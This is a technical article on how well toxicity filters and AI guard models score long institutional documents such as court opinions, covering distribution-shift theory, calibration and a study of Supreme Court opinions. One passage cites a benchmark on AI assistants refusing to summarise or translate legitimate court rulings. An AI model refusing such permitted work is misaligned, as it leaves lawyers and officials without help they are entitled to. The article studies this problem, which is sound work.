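# How Reliable Safety Classifiers Are on Long Institutional Documents

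## Harm classifiers and long institutional documents

A harm classifier is a model that scores or labels text for the kinds of harmful content its makers chose to cover, such as insults, threats, sexual material, or instructions for violence. The classifier acts as a filter when its score determines whether a text gets through. Publishers have used such filters on comment sections for about a decade, and AI companies now use them on people's questions to chat systems and on the systems' answers.

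Harm classifiers are also used on institutional documents, which are long formal texts that courts, legislatures, agencies, companies and similar bodies produce. Court opinions and commission reports are very different from the comments and chat messages used to train most of these classifiers. A score of 0.9 may be a good reason to remove a forum post, but only tests on institutional documents can show whether that score means anything similar on page 40 of a murder appeal.

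### From labelled examples to a verdict

Developers usually build a harm classifier from a written policy and thousands of example texts. Annotators label each text safe or unsafe under the policy, and a training program adjusts the model until its scores match the labels. OpenAI notes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that the training data include the labels but not the policy, so the model can only infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. If most of the unsafe examples contain a swear word and few of the safe ones do, the model can learn to label texts unsafe because they contain that word.

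The trained model returns a score, typically between 0 and 1. An operator picks a threshold, say 0.5, and flags everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. Because the operator sets the threshold separately from the model, it is easy to reuse in a setting where it no longer fits.

### Word lists, comment classifiers and guard models

A word list is a crude filter that needs no training. A program flags any text that contains a listed word. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) report in *Pile of Law* that the makers of C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, filtered it this way.

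Comment classifiers replace the list with a trained model. The best known is Perspective, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. They report that Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic when it is rude or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. That definition suits a newspaper's comment section. Jigsaw reports in *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* that the service is used almost two billion times a day.

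Perspective scores short texts. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a newer model trained on 38 million labelled records from the service's own traffic and built for inputs of 512 bytes, or about 85 English words. Jigsaw first deployed it for ten additional languages. Hartmann and colleagues report that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each text a client sent, a limit its published documentation omits.

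As of early December 2026, Perspective is still in service, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day. Jigsaw stopped taking usage requests in February and offers no direct help with migration. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun the studies that relied on Perspective. Reruns were already unreliable because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite one group that rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version and found that it labelled 49% fewer of them toxic.

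Detoxify, from the company Unitary, is a family of comment classifiers that anyone can download, so it will outlast Perspective. Like Perspective, it was trained on online comments. Unitary used those that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, over a million in all according to Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*. Some come from Civil Comments, a commenting service, and the rest from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue over articles. One Detoxify model, Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, builds on the language model RoBERTa, which can process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, less than a page and a half of print.

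Guard models are harm classifiers built from language models to check the prompts and replies of a chat system. An early one is Meta's Llama Guard. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, took opening messages from conversations that the AI company Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness, generated replies with one of Meta's own models, and had an in-house team label the messages and replies under six categories of harm. This gave 13,997 prompts with their replies, and three quarters of them were used for training. The training sequences were 4,096 tokens long and had to hold the policy text as well as the conversation. The model's output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as the score.

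Qwen (2025), the model team at Alibaba, trained Qwen3Guard on a much larger set of over 1.19 million prompts and replies, partly human-annotated and partly synthetic. Some of the replies include a reasoning model's intermediate "thinking", which can run long. Qwen also added a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context or whose policy applies. An operator can count such text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

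OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and a text to judge, and returns a decision with its reasoning. This design is attractive for institutional documents because an archive could write a policy that exempts quotation. OpenAI says that the model is slow and costly to run at scale, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform it.

These designs differ a good deal, but developers train and evaluate guard models "almost exclusively on short text", according to *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026).

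### Where filters meet institutional documents

Harm classifiers process the most institutional text when developers filter training data for language models, which happens out of public view. Hartmann and colleagues count 29 papers that used Perspective for this purpose. Filtering methods vary widely. Henderson and colleagues report that C4 used a word list, Gopher used Google's SafeSearch, The Pile dropped whole sources ad hoc, and GPT-3 used no toxicity filter. Their own collection, Pile of Law, holds about 256 gigabytes of court opinions, contracts, statutes, agency publications and similar material. A filter that wrongly flags legal prose would remove some of this kind of text, leaving the model less law to learn from.

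Lawyers and officials also use AI assistants to summarise or translate files. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) presents a benchmark for this use, drawn from over 15,000 criminal rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The rulings were narrowed down to 648 extracts, which three language models ranked by severity, and the top 100 form the benchmark. Of these, 89% concern sexual content or minors and the rest physical violence. All are public court text that a clerk might legitimately need to process, and all are liable to trigger an assistant's safety mechanisms. The benchmark concerns refusals by the assistant itself, so it is only indirect evidence about a separate guard model placed in front of the assistant.

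A library that puts a century of digitised records online may also want a classifier to find the passages that need a warning or a redaction, because its staff could not read them all. Missed passages and false alarms both cause problems, but a person can usually check the flagged passages before anything is removed, which rarely happens when filtering training data.

### Five differences from comments and chat

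Institutional documents differ from comments and chat in their formal register, their frequent mention of harmful language, their age and scanning errors, their length, and the low share of harmful texts among them. Most studies test only one or two of these differences, so a good result doesn't show that a classifier can handle the others. For example, an experiment on misspelled comments is relevant to scanning errors but not to the formal language of court documents, and one that hides a threat in encyclopedia articles tests only the effect of length.

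A classifier that relies on rudeness can miss harmful content written in a formal register. Comment classifiers are trained on many sentences like "Get these people out of our town." The sentence "The committee recommends the removal of all such families beyond the municipal boundary" expresses the same demand, but it contains no rude words and isn't part of a discussion that an offended reader could leave. Henderson and colleagues note that the legal profession polices open epithets strongly while its norms permit speech with implicit bias. Legal text therefore gives such a classifier few cues. The classifier can also score harmless judgments too high if routine legal words like "assault" and "victim" raise the score.

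The second difference depends on a distinction from philosophy of language between using a harmful expression and mentioning it. A writer uses the expression by insulting or threatening someone with it, and mentions it by quoting or describing it without doing so. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a judge who writes that a plaintiff's supervisor called her a certain epithet, and spells the epithet out because the case depends on it. A standard based on intent would pass the sentence, but a word list or a standard based on profanity would flag it. They argue that epithets in modern legal writing appear mostly in quotations like this one. Legislative transcripts are less predictable, because professional rules for lawyers do not bind elected politicians.

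Even on ordinary web pages, classifiers have trouble distinguishing text that discusses harm from text that promotes it. Unitary warns that Detoxify is likely to label a comment toxic if it contains swearing or insults, whatever the author's tone or intent. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) use three labels: Safe, Topical (the text discusses a harm) and Toxic (the text promotes it). An article on suicide prevention is Topical, though a filter with only two labels may flag it for the word "self-harm". The third label helps, but when they trained a model on this scheme, most of its false alarms were pages that only reported hateful or violent incidents, as a large part of court writing does.

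To keep its classifier from tying labels to surface phrasing, the Qwen team paired unsafe prompts with safe lookalikes, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". A classifier trained this way can still fail to distinguish text that reports harm from text that is harmful, because a court judgment describing how a defendant made a bomb resembles neither kind of prompt.

Old documents pose problems for classifiers because they use dated vocabulary and because scanning introduces errors. Britain's Idiots Act of 1886 has in its title a word that today's comment raters would take for an insult, and scanning software can turn "burn" into "bum". The nearest evidence on damaged text in the Perspective literature comes from Lees and colleagues, who swapped letters in English comments for lookalikes ("@" or "4" for "a") at rates up to 50%. Every model they tested got worse at telling toxic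 comments from harmless ones as the rate rose. Their newer model recovered fully after further training on comments with 30% of the letters swapped. Those swaps imitate people trying to evade a filter, and scanners make different mistakes, so the result supports a general concern that damaged text makes classifiers less reliable, but its figures may not apply to scanned documents.

Length is the easiest difference to quantify. A court opinion of 10,000 words has roughly 60,000 characters, and Perspective's 501 characters cover less than 1% of it, probably the names of the parties. The usual remedy is to split the document into chunks and score each separately, but this makes it harder to recognize when a document only mentions harmful language. If a chunk starts just after "the witness testified that he shouted", the classifier sees the shouted words without the attribution. A model with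 a longer context window avoids the split, but Chen and colleagues found that guard models catch less of the harm in long inputs.

The last factor is prevalence, the share of texts that are harmful. Training sets are often close to balanced. In Llama Guard's data, 7,228 of the 13,997 prompts (about 52%) are safe. The Qwen team found that raising the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from 1:1 to 2:1 made its classifier more permissive on borderline cases. Real collections are far less balanced. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1–4.1% of the text in large web collections is toxic, and even among the Swiss criminal rulings, the vast majority contain nothing graphic. An agency's annual reports might contain no harmful text, in which case every flag is a false alarm.

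### Counting the errors

Suppose a filter scores 1,000 documents, of which 20 are harmful. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Some studies instead report the false negative rate, which *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, defines as the proportion of unsafe content classified as safe. This rate is always one minus recall, so here it is 20%.

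Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful. Here it is 16 of 65, or about 25%, so the flagged documents include about three harmless ones for every harmful one. If half the documents were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 94%.

Many papers combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1, which is 0.38 for this table. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 of 82.9% for both sizes of that model on a set of moderation examples. About 31% of those examples are toxic, so the figure doesn't predict F1 on a collection where 2% are. Mendu and colleagues tested something closer to long documents when they ran Perspective over 491 web pages in chunks of 500 characters. Precision was 0.80 and recall was 0.51, so Perspective missed about half of the toxic pages in a sample deliberately chosen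 to include many of them.

All these measures depend on the threshold. Calibration concerns the scores themselves: a classifier is well calibrated if, of the texts it scores at 0.7, 70% are harmful. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. Sort the texts into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed share of harmful texts, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

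ECE = Σ (texts in bin ÷ all texts) × |average score − share harmful|

Papers often use ten or more bins, but two are enough to show how ECE is calculated. Suppose the 65 flagged documents have an average score of 0.80, but only 25% are harmful, a gap of 0.55. The other 935 have an average score of 0.05, and 0.4% are harmful, a gap of about 0.05. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the documents gives an ECE of 0.08. That looks small because the harmless majority dominates the average, but the error is very large among the flagged documents, the only ones anyone will act on.

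Perspective's scores never had this meaning on real collections. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset split evenly between toxic and non-toxic text. Jigsaw published guidance on thresholds, but researchers had validated those thresholds only for particular collections and tasks. Each study chose its own threshold, often without explaining why.

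## What the theory of distribution shift predicts

Guarantees in machine learning normally assume that a model's training data and its later inputs come from the same distribution. The theory of distribution shift studies what happens when they don't. Its main theorems hold for classifiers in general, so they limit what anyone can conclude about how a comment classifier performs on court opinions without testing it on them. None of these theorems is specifically about harm classifiers or long documents, and the theory's usual examples are spam filters, product reviews and medical images.

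### Three kinds of shift

Write x for a text and y for its correct label, with y = 1 if the text is harmful and y = 0 if it is harmless. The source is a probability distribution p(x, y) over labelled texts, and the target is another one, q(x, y). Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, start from the two ways to factor such a distribution:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

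Here p(x) is how common a text is, p(y | x) is the chance that this particular text is harmful, p(y) gives the share of harmful texts, and p(x | y) describes what harmful or harmless texts look like. Each kind of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone:

- Covariate shift: q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y | x) = p(y | x)
- Prevalence shift: q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y)
- Concept shift: q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x), but q(x) = p(x)

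Covariate shift occurs if a company adds contracts to a stream of chat messages and keeps its policy. Prevalence shift occurs if a forum's users start making fewer threats, but the threats still read like the old ones. An archive that accepts verbatim slurs which a forum would remove has a different concept of harm, so the same text gets different labels. The names vary between authors, and prevalence shift is also called "prior shift" or "label shift". *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, opens with a chapter by Amos Storkey that divides shifts more finely, into six cases.

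Moving from online comments to court opinions probably involves all three shifts at once. Kouw and Loog call such mixtures the hardest setting, where learning is often impossible unless the two domains are related in some other way.

An analyst can't tell from unlabelled documents which shift has occurred. Suppose a classifier flags 4% of comments and 12% of an archive. The archive may contain more harm, more harmless quotation, or material that its own policy would label differently. Tasche (2023) explains that many joint distributions of texts and labels fit the same unlabelled texts perfectly, so an analyst has to assume something about the shift before estimating anything. Covariate shift is the popular assumption, but Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) write in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* that it "cannot be verified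 statistically".

### Prevalence and precision

Prevalence shift is the easiest to calculate. If harmful texts look the same in source and target, and harmless texts do too, then recall r and the false positive rate f carry over unchanged. Precision changes with the prevalence π:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Take a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and run it on 100,000 documents.

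| Prevalence | Harmful documents flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The filter is the same in every row. In the last row, a reviewer has to read 5,085 flagged documents to find 90 harmful ones. For half of the flags to be right at that prevalence, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. A rate that low is also hard to check, because a test on 1,000 harmless documents would produce only about one false alarm on average.

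Scores also need correcting when the share of harmful texts changes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text with a given score is harmful change in proportion to the odds in the whole collection. A score of 0.7, calibrated on a collection where half the texts are harmful, means odds of 7 to 3. In a collection where 1% are harmful, the same score means odds of 7 to 297, or a probability of 2.3%. Perspective's scores would need this correction because they are normalised against an even split of harmful and harmless texts.

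This is the optimistic case because it assumes that harmless texts look alike in source and target. Harmless chat is mostly homework and recipes, but harmless court opinions include murder appeals. The false positive rate on these appeals could be far from 5%, and the formula does not give that rate.

### Reweighting the source

Under covariate shift it is possible, in principle, to calculate a classifier's error on the target from labelled source texts alone. Let ℓ(h(x), y) be the loss when classifier h labels text x and the correct label is y, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The target risk R_q(h) is the average loss over the target:

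R_q(h) = Σ q(x) q(y | x) ℓ(h(x), y)

where the sum runs over all texts and labels. Covariate shift allows p(y | x) to replace q(y | x). Multiplying and dividing by p(x) then gives

R_q(h) = Σ p(x) p(y | x) [q(x) / p(x)] ℓ(h(x), y) = E_p[w(x) ℓ(h(x), y)], with w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Importance weighting gives each source text x a weight w(x), which is how many times as common the text is in the target as in the source. With these weights, the source risk equals the target risk.

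Suppose the source is 1% formal text and 99% chat, the target is half formal text and half chat, and the classifier errs on 5% of chat and 40% of formal text. Its error on the source is 5.35%, which looks fine. Weighting each formal text by 0.5/0.01 = 50 and each chat text by 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.505 gives an error of 22.5%, which is the correct figure for the target.

The derivation divides by p(x), so it fails for any kind of text that the source lacks. If the source in this example contained only chat, its labels could not be used to estimate the error on the formal half of the target. The target error would be 2.5% plus half of the unknown error rate on formal text, so it could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%. More chat data would not narrow that range. Theorists therefore add an assumption, often called overlap, that every kind of text in the target also occurs in the source. This assumption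 is false for an archive, because a source made up of newspaper comments contains no Victorian statutes.

The weights are also hard to obtain, because nobody knows how probable a whole document is under either distribution. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard workaround. A second classifier, called a discriminator, is trained on equal numbers of unlabelled source and target texts to estimate the probability g(x) that a text came from the source. The weight is then w(x) = (1 − g(x))/g(x). A weight of 50 corresponds to g of about 2%, and the weight grows without limit as g approaches zero. A discriminator could tell most court opinions from chat messages by the citations alone, so the estimate would rest on the few source texts that happen to resemble an opinion.

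Developers can also train with these weights, but this doesn't always help. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, trace the classic answer to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's work in 2000: weighting helps when the model is too simple to express the true rule, because such a model will be wrong on some inputs and the weights affect which ones. A model that can express the rule will learn it from enough data without weights. Gogolashvili and colleagues extend the case for weighting to flexible kernel models, which can also be unable to express the true rule. They also cite experiments in which the effect of weighting a deep network mostly faded as training went on. A developer may therefore reasonably train a large guard model without weights, but still needs them to estimate its target error from source labels.

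### Effective sample size

Weighting has a cost even where source and target do overlap, because a few texts end up carrying much of the total. Effective sample size measures this. For n source texts with weights w₁ to wₙ it is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With equal weights, n_eff is n. A sample of 10,000 source texts with the proportions above has 100 formal texts with a weight of 50 each and 9,900 chat texts with a weight of 0.505 each. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 252,525, so n_eff = 100,000,000/252,525 ≈ 396. The 10,000 labelled texts are therefore roughly equivalent to 396 labelled texts from the target itself.

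Even the figure of 396 overstates how well the source covers formal text, because half of the target is chat, which the source covers well. There are only 100 examples of formal text. If the classifier gets 40 of them wrong, the standard error of the 40% error rate is about 5 percentage points.

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, express effective sample size as a share of n, here about 4%, and relate it to a guarantee on target error. The guarantee's margin grows with one over the square root of that share, so it is about five times wider here than it would be without a shift. They also prove that describing texts by more features can never raise the effective sample size in the underlying population, and may lower it. For example, if one in ten of the formal source texts contains quoted abuse, but half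 of the formal target texts do, those ten source texts get a weight of 250 each and n_eff drops from 396 to about 143. Maia Polo and Vicente recommend reducing the number of features before weighting. This could backfire for a harm classifier, because it might remove the features that separate quotation from abuse.

In the worst cases the weights have no upper limit. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that weighted estimates are right on average but can be useless in any one sample. In one of their examples, source and target are bell curves with the same centre, but the target is ten times as wide. A source sample contains very few points far from the centre, and these get such large weights that they determine which classifier the algorithm picks. In a related simulation, with the source 0.3 times as wide as the target, a weighted learner still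 had an error near 50% after 5,000 training points. At 0.75 times as wide, learning succeeded fairly quickly. The two cases differ in whether the average squared weight is finite, which for these curves requires a ratio above about 0.71. When it is finite, Cortes and colleagues prove a guarantee for unbounded weights, but it tightens more slowly as data grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving its margin takes about 6.3 times as much data, compared with 4 times when the weights are bounded.

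That guarantee treats the weights as known. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*. They first compare the target with a blend of source and target, which keeps the ratio bounded. With an even blend, the ratio cannot exceed 2, and the weight of 50 above corresponds to a ratio of 1.96. They then cap the estimate and convert it back into an ordinary weight. Their method achieves near-optimal learning rates for regression, provided there is enough unlabelled text and the weights satisfy a condition slightly stronger than a finite average square. This is progress on handling text that is rare in the source, but the method still relies on overlap between source and target, so it can't help with kinds of document that the source lacks.

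### Calibration can break while every label stays put

Covariate shift can make a classifier miscalibrated even though each text's chance of being harmful stays the same. Many different texts get the same score, and the shift can change the mix of those texts and therefore the fraction that are harmful.

Suppose a score of 0.7 covers two kinds of text: chat insults, of which 90% are harmful, and quotations of insults, of which 10% are. In the source, the texts with this score are 75% insults and 25% quotations:

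0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70

The score is perfectly calibrated. In a collection of court opinions the mix might be 5% insults and 95% quotations:

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14

Only 14% of the texts scored 0.7 are now harmful. An operator who removes all of them expects 30 mistakes per 100 removals but makes 86. The classifier and the policy are the same as before, and an insult is still harmful 90% of the time. A score of 0.7 would still have meant a 70% chance of harm only if all the texts with that score had the same chance of being harmful.

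The usual fix is temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores with a single number fitted on labelled examples. Park and colleagues point out that this method assumes the test and training distributions are the same. If it were fitted on source texts, it would leave the 0.7 in this example unchanged. An operator with labelled target texts could restore calibration by mapping 0.7 to 0.14, but insults and quotations would still get the same score. Park and colleagues similarly note that a forecaster that gives every input the overall base rate is calibrated but uninformative.

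Their own method weights the source examples with the discriminator's estimates before recalibrating. In their experiments, it beat earlier methods under covariate shift. Its guarantee requires an upper limit U on the weights and multiplies the discriminator's excess error by (1 + U)⁴. If the largest weight is 50, that factor is about 6.8 million. To keep the weights small, they also train a representation in which source and target texts look alike. Measurement is needed to tell how far off the scores of real guard models are on unfamiliar text, and later measurements of their ECE address this.

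### The Ben-David bound

The best-known general result doesn't assume covariate shift at all. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a class H of possible classifiers, such as all the settings of one network. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, they prove that every classifier h in the class satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

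Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates on source and target texts. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on source texts and at some rate on target texts. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

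To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. When h is wrong on a target text, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so h's target error is at most h*'s target error plus their rate of disagreement on the target. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most ½ d. They can disagree on a source text only when at least one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

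The bound is nearly uninformative for chat messages and court opinions. Suppose one classifier in H flags every court opinion and no chat messages, and another flags nothing. They disagree on every court opinion (the target) and on no chat message (the source), so d = 2 and the upper bound on target error is 100% plus the bound's other terms. A large neural network could almost certainly learn to behave like the first classifier. The harm classifier's actual target error could still be tiny if it relies on features that mean the same thing in both kinds of text. The divergence measures how differently any two classifiers in H could behave on the target, but an operator needs to know how one particular classifier behaves.

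Calculating the best joint error, λ, requires labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues concede that with enough of those "we would not need to adapt a source classifier in the first place". In their experiments on Amazon reviews, they left λ out as negligible. Reviews of different products use very different vocabularies, but a single classifier that covered all the words of praise and complaint would probably do well on every product. They estimated divergence by training a linear classifier to tell the product types apart. With clothing reviews as the target, more distant product types gave higher errors, so the measure ranked the sources sensibly. However, the values themselves were much too high. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing, and Ben-David and colleagues say their plots of the bound are "not meant to be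 numerical proxies for the true error".

Later bounds have mostly had the same trouble. Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 papers and found that none had computed the full value of its bound. They then computed four bounds for neural networks, on digit images and chest X-rays, under covariate shift with overlap. All four bounds exceeded 100% error until the researchers used part of the training data to find a better starting point for the calculation, which made some of the bounds tight. The tightest one they could estimate relied on importance weighting, which requires overlap.

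*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, without target labels, no method can guarantee low target error from covariate shift and a small divergence alone, or from covariate shift and a small λ alone. In the paper's simplest example, inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source uses the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target uses the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. The divergence is tiny because the two sets are so finely interleaved, and covariate shift holds because no point appears in both sets with conflicting labels. Yet a classifier that is perfect on the source gets practically the whole target wrong. The same problem applies to long documents, since hardly any two are identical. Any labelling of an archive is formally consistent with covariate shift from online comments, so the assumption is informative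 only when combined with a claim about which texts count as similar.

The same paper gives two examples with identical unlabelled data but reversed target labels. Reweighting lowers the target error from 100% to zero in the first example and raises it from zero to 100% in the second.

These results identify situations in which a good score on the source data doesn't guarantee a good score on the target data. Using a comment classifier to score court opinions is clearly one of them. The results don't establish that the classifier will fail on court opinions, or whether it would fail through misses or false alarms.

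### Chunking can change the kind of shift

Which shift a classifier faces depends on what it receives as input. Split a document into the chunk c that the classifier scores and the rest of the document r. Suppose that for whole documents there is pure covariate shift, so that anyone who has read both c and r would give the chunk the same label wherever the document came from. The classifier sees only c, and for c alone the chance of harm is

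q(y | c) = Σ q(y | c, r) q(r | c)

where the sum runs over all possible surroundings r. The first factor is the same in source and target. The second is not, because the same words appear in different surroundings. Take the chunk "I'll burn your house down." In chat logs the surroundings are usually a quarrel. In court opinions they are usually a judge's account of the evidence. If 95% of the source occurrences are real threats and 2% of the target occurrences are, then p(y = 1 | c) = 0.95 and q(y = 1 | c) = 0.02. The same input deserves a different label, which is concept shift, and cutting up the document produced it.

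After this change, the remedies for covariate shift stop working. Importance weighting requires p(y | x) and q(y | x) to be equal, and for chunks they are not. Kouw and Loog note that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled target data. A larger model doesn't help either, because the words that mark the text as a quotation are in another chunk. In the calibration example, the text may still have contained those words, so a better classifier could have learned to use them.

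The best joint error also rises. Suppose such chunks make up 4% of both source and target. A classifier that receives only the chunk must either flag them all and misclassify nearly all of them in the target, or pass them all and misclassify nearly all of them in the source. Either way, these chunks alone add at least 3.9 percentage points to the sum of its source and target error rates.

Lost context can also hide harm. The sentence "The committee recommends the removal of all such families" reads like housing policy if the families are identified only in an earlier chunk.

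Overlapping chunks help when the words that determine the correct label are nearby, and so does putting the document's title or the speaker's name at the top of every chunk. Neither method will recover a heading such as "Testimony of the complainant" from twelve pages earlier unless someone designs the chunks to include it. Scoring the whole document at once restores the context but lowers recall.

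Chunking can distort the test set in the same way. If annotators see only the chunk, they will label the quoted threat harmful, just as the classifier does, so the error won't show up in the results.

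## Supreme Court opinions scored by four toxicity filters

A comment classifier's behavior on court opinions can't be predicted from theory, so it has to be tested. In 2022, Henderson and colleagues ran four filters on US Supreme Court opinions. This remains the most direct test of harm classifiers on institutional text. The filters are now old, so their exact scores are partly of historical interest, but developers still train on the same opinions.

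### The corpus and the filters

The opinions come from Pile of Law, a dataset of about 10 million documents from 35 sources. Court opinions and filings make up more than half of its 256 gigabytes, and the rest includes veterans' benefits decisions, credit card agreements and the letters of the American founders. Documents in the largest set of opinions average about 2,300 words, and its congressional hearings average about 32,000.

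Henderson and colleagues left nearly all of this text unfiltered so that other researchers could learn filtering rules from it. The exception was posts from two legal-advice forums on Reddit, from which they removed profanity using one of the filters they later tested. They also listed the rules that restrain offensive language in each source. For example, they expect no epithets in the Federal Rules of Evidence but some archaic and derogatory terms in state codes. They propose that developers treat the courts' own norms as a minimum standard for training data, removing deliberate uses of slurs but keeping quotations. A filter that met this standard would remove almost nothing from modern opinions.

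The four filters were Perspective, Detoxify, profanity-check and Toxigen. Profanity-check is a small open-source program that estimates the probability that a text is profane, and Toxigen is a classifier trained on machine-generated statements designed to capture implicit hate speech. The researchers split the opinions into sentences and scored each sentence separately, which keeps document length out of the main comparison. They compared the filters with each other and not with human labels, so the study gives no recall or false positive rate for any of them.

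### Agreement by decade

The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each rater flagged texts at random but at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

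Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal when flags are rare. Suppose two filters each flag 20 of 1,000 sentences, but only 5 of the same ones. They agree on 97% of sentences, but two filters that each flagged 2% at random would agree on 96.1%, so kappa is only about 0.23. The same correction applies to human raters. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators which of 500 web sentences they would remove. The annotators agreed on 85%, but kappa was 0.46 because they would have agreed on about 72% by chance.

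Henderson and colleagues plotted kappa for each decade of Supreme Court sentences and found that agreement between profanity-check and Perspective was very low but rose over time. They take this as a sign that filters have trouble with text from the distant past. They add that Detoxify and Perspective may agree more than other pairs because the two seem to have similar training data. If so, a flag from both is not really independent confirmation that a sentence is toxic.

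The rise over time has another possible explanation, because kappa also depends on the share of sentences that are harmful. If two filters each catch 80% of harmful sentences, wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently, kappa is 0.23 when 0.5% of the sentences are harmful and 0.63 when 5% are. Kappa may therefore have risen because later opinions use more familiar English, or because they contain more sentences that any filter would flag. Comparing decades with similar flag rates would help distinguish these explanations.

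### The spike in civil rights cases

Henderson and colleagues counted the sentences that each filter scored as more likely toxic than not, separating civil rights cases from the rest. In the civil rights cases, the share of these sentences rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when legal segregation ended in the United States. The researchers attribute the rise to many opinions quoting or describing racist laws before striking them down. This is plausible, and the rise appears with only some filters, as would be expected if they treat quotations differently. However, the researchers did not count the quotations.

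A second analysis used each filter's score for the sentence at the 97.5th percentile of toxicity in every opinion since 1875, which reduces the influence of a few outliers. The average of these scores rose from the late 1940s, when the civil rights era began. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the decision that ended official school segregation, Perspective's score at that percentile was 0.535, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag at least one sentence in forty.

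### Three sentences and a warning

Henderson and colleagues illustrate the problem with one sentence from each of three cases. *Hunter v. Erickson* struck down a city charter amendment that made fair-housing laws harder to pass, and *Loving v. Virginia* struck down a ban on interracial marriage. *Dred Scott v. Sandford* held that Black Americans descended from slaves could not be citizens.

| Case | Sentence | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | Toxigen |
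|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter* (1969) | Denies that a majority has to be shielded from discrimination | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving* (1967) | Quotes the law that made interracial marriage a felony | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott* (1857) | Denies citizenship to a free Black person whose ancestors were slaves | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

They warn that document-level filtering could easily delete *Hunter* and *Loving* while leaving *Dred Scott* in the training data. The table supports the warning about *Loving* well, since the sentence from *Loving* scores higher than the one from *Dred Scott* with every filter. Only Toxigen's scores support the warning about *Hunter*. A Toxigen threshold between 0.54 and 0.81 would flag the sentences from *Hunter* and *Loving* but not the one from *Dred Scott*. With any of the other three filters, a threshold low enough to flag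 the sentence from *Hunter* would also flag the one from *Dred Scott*.

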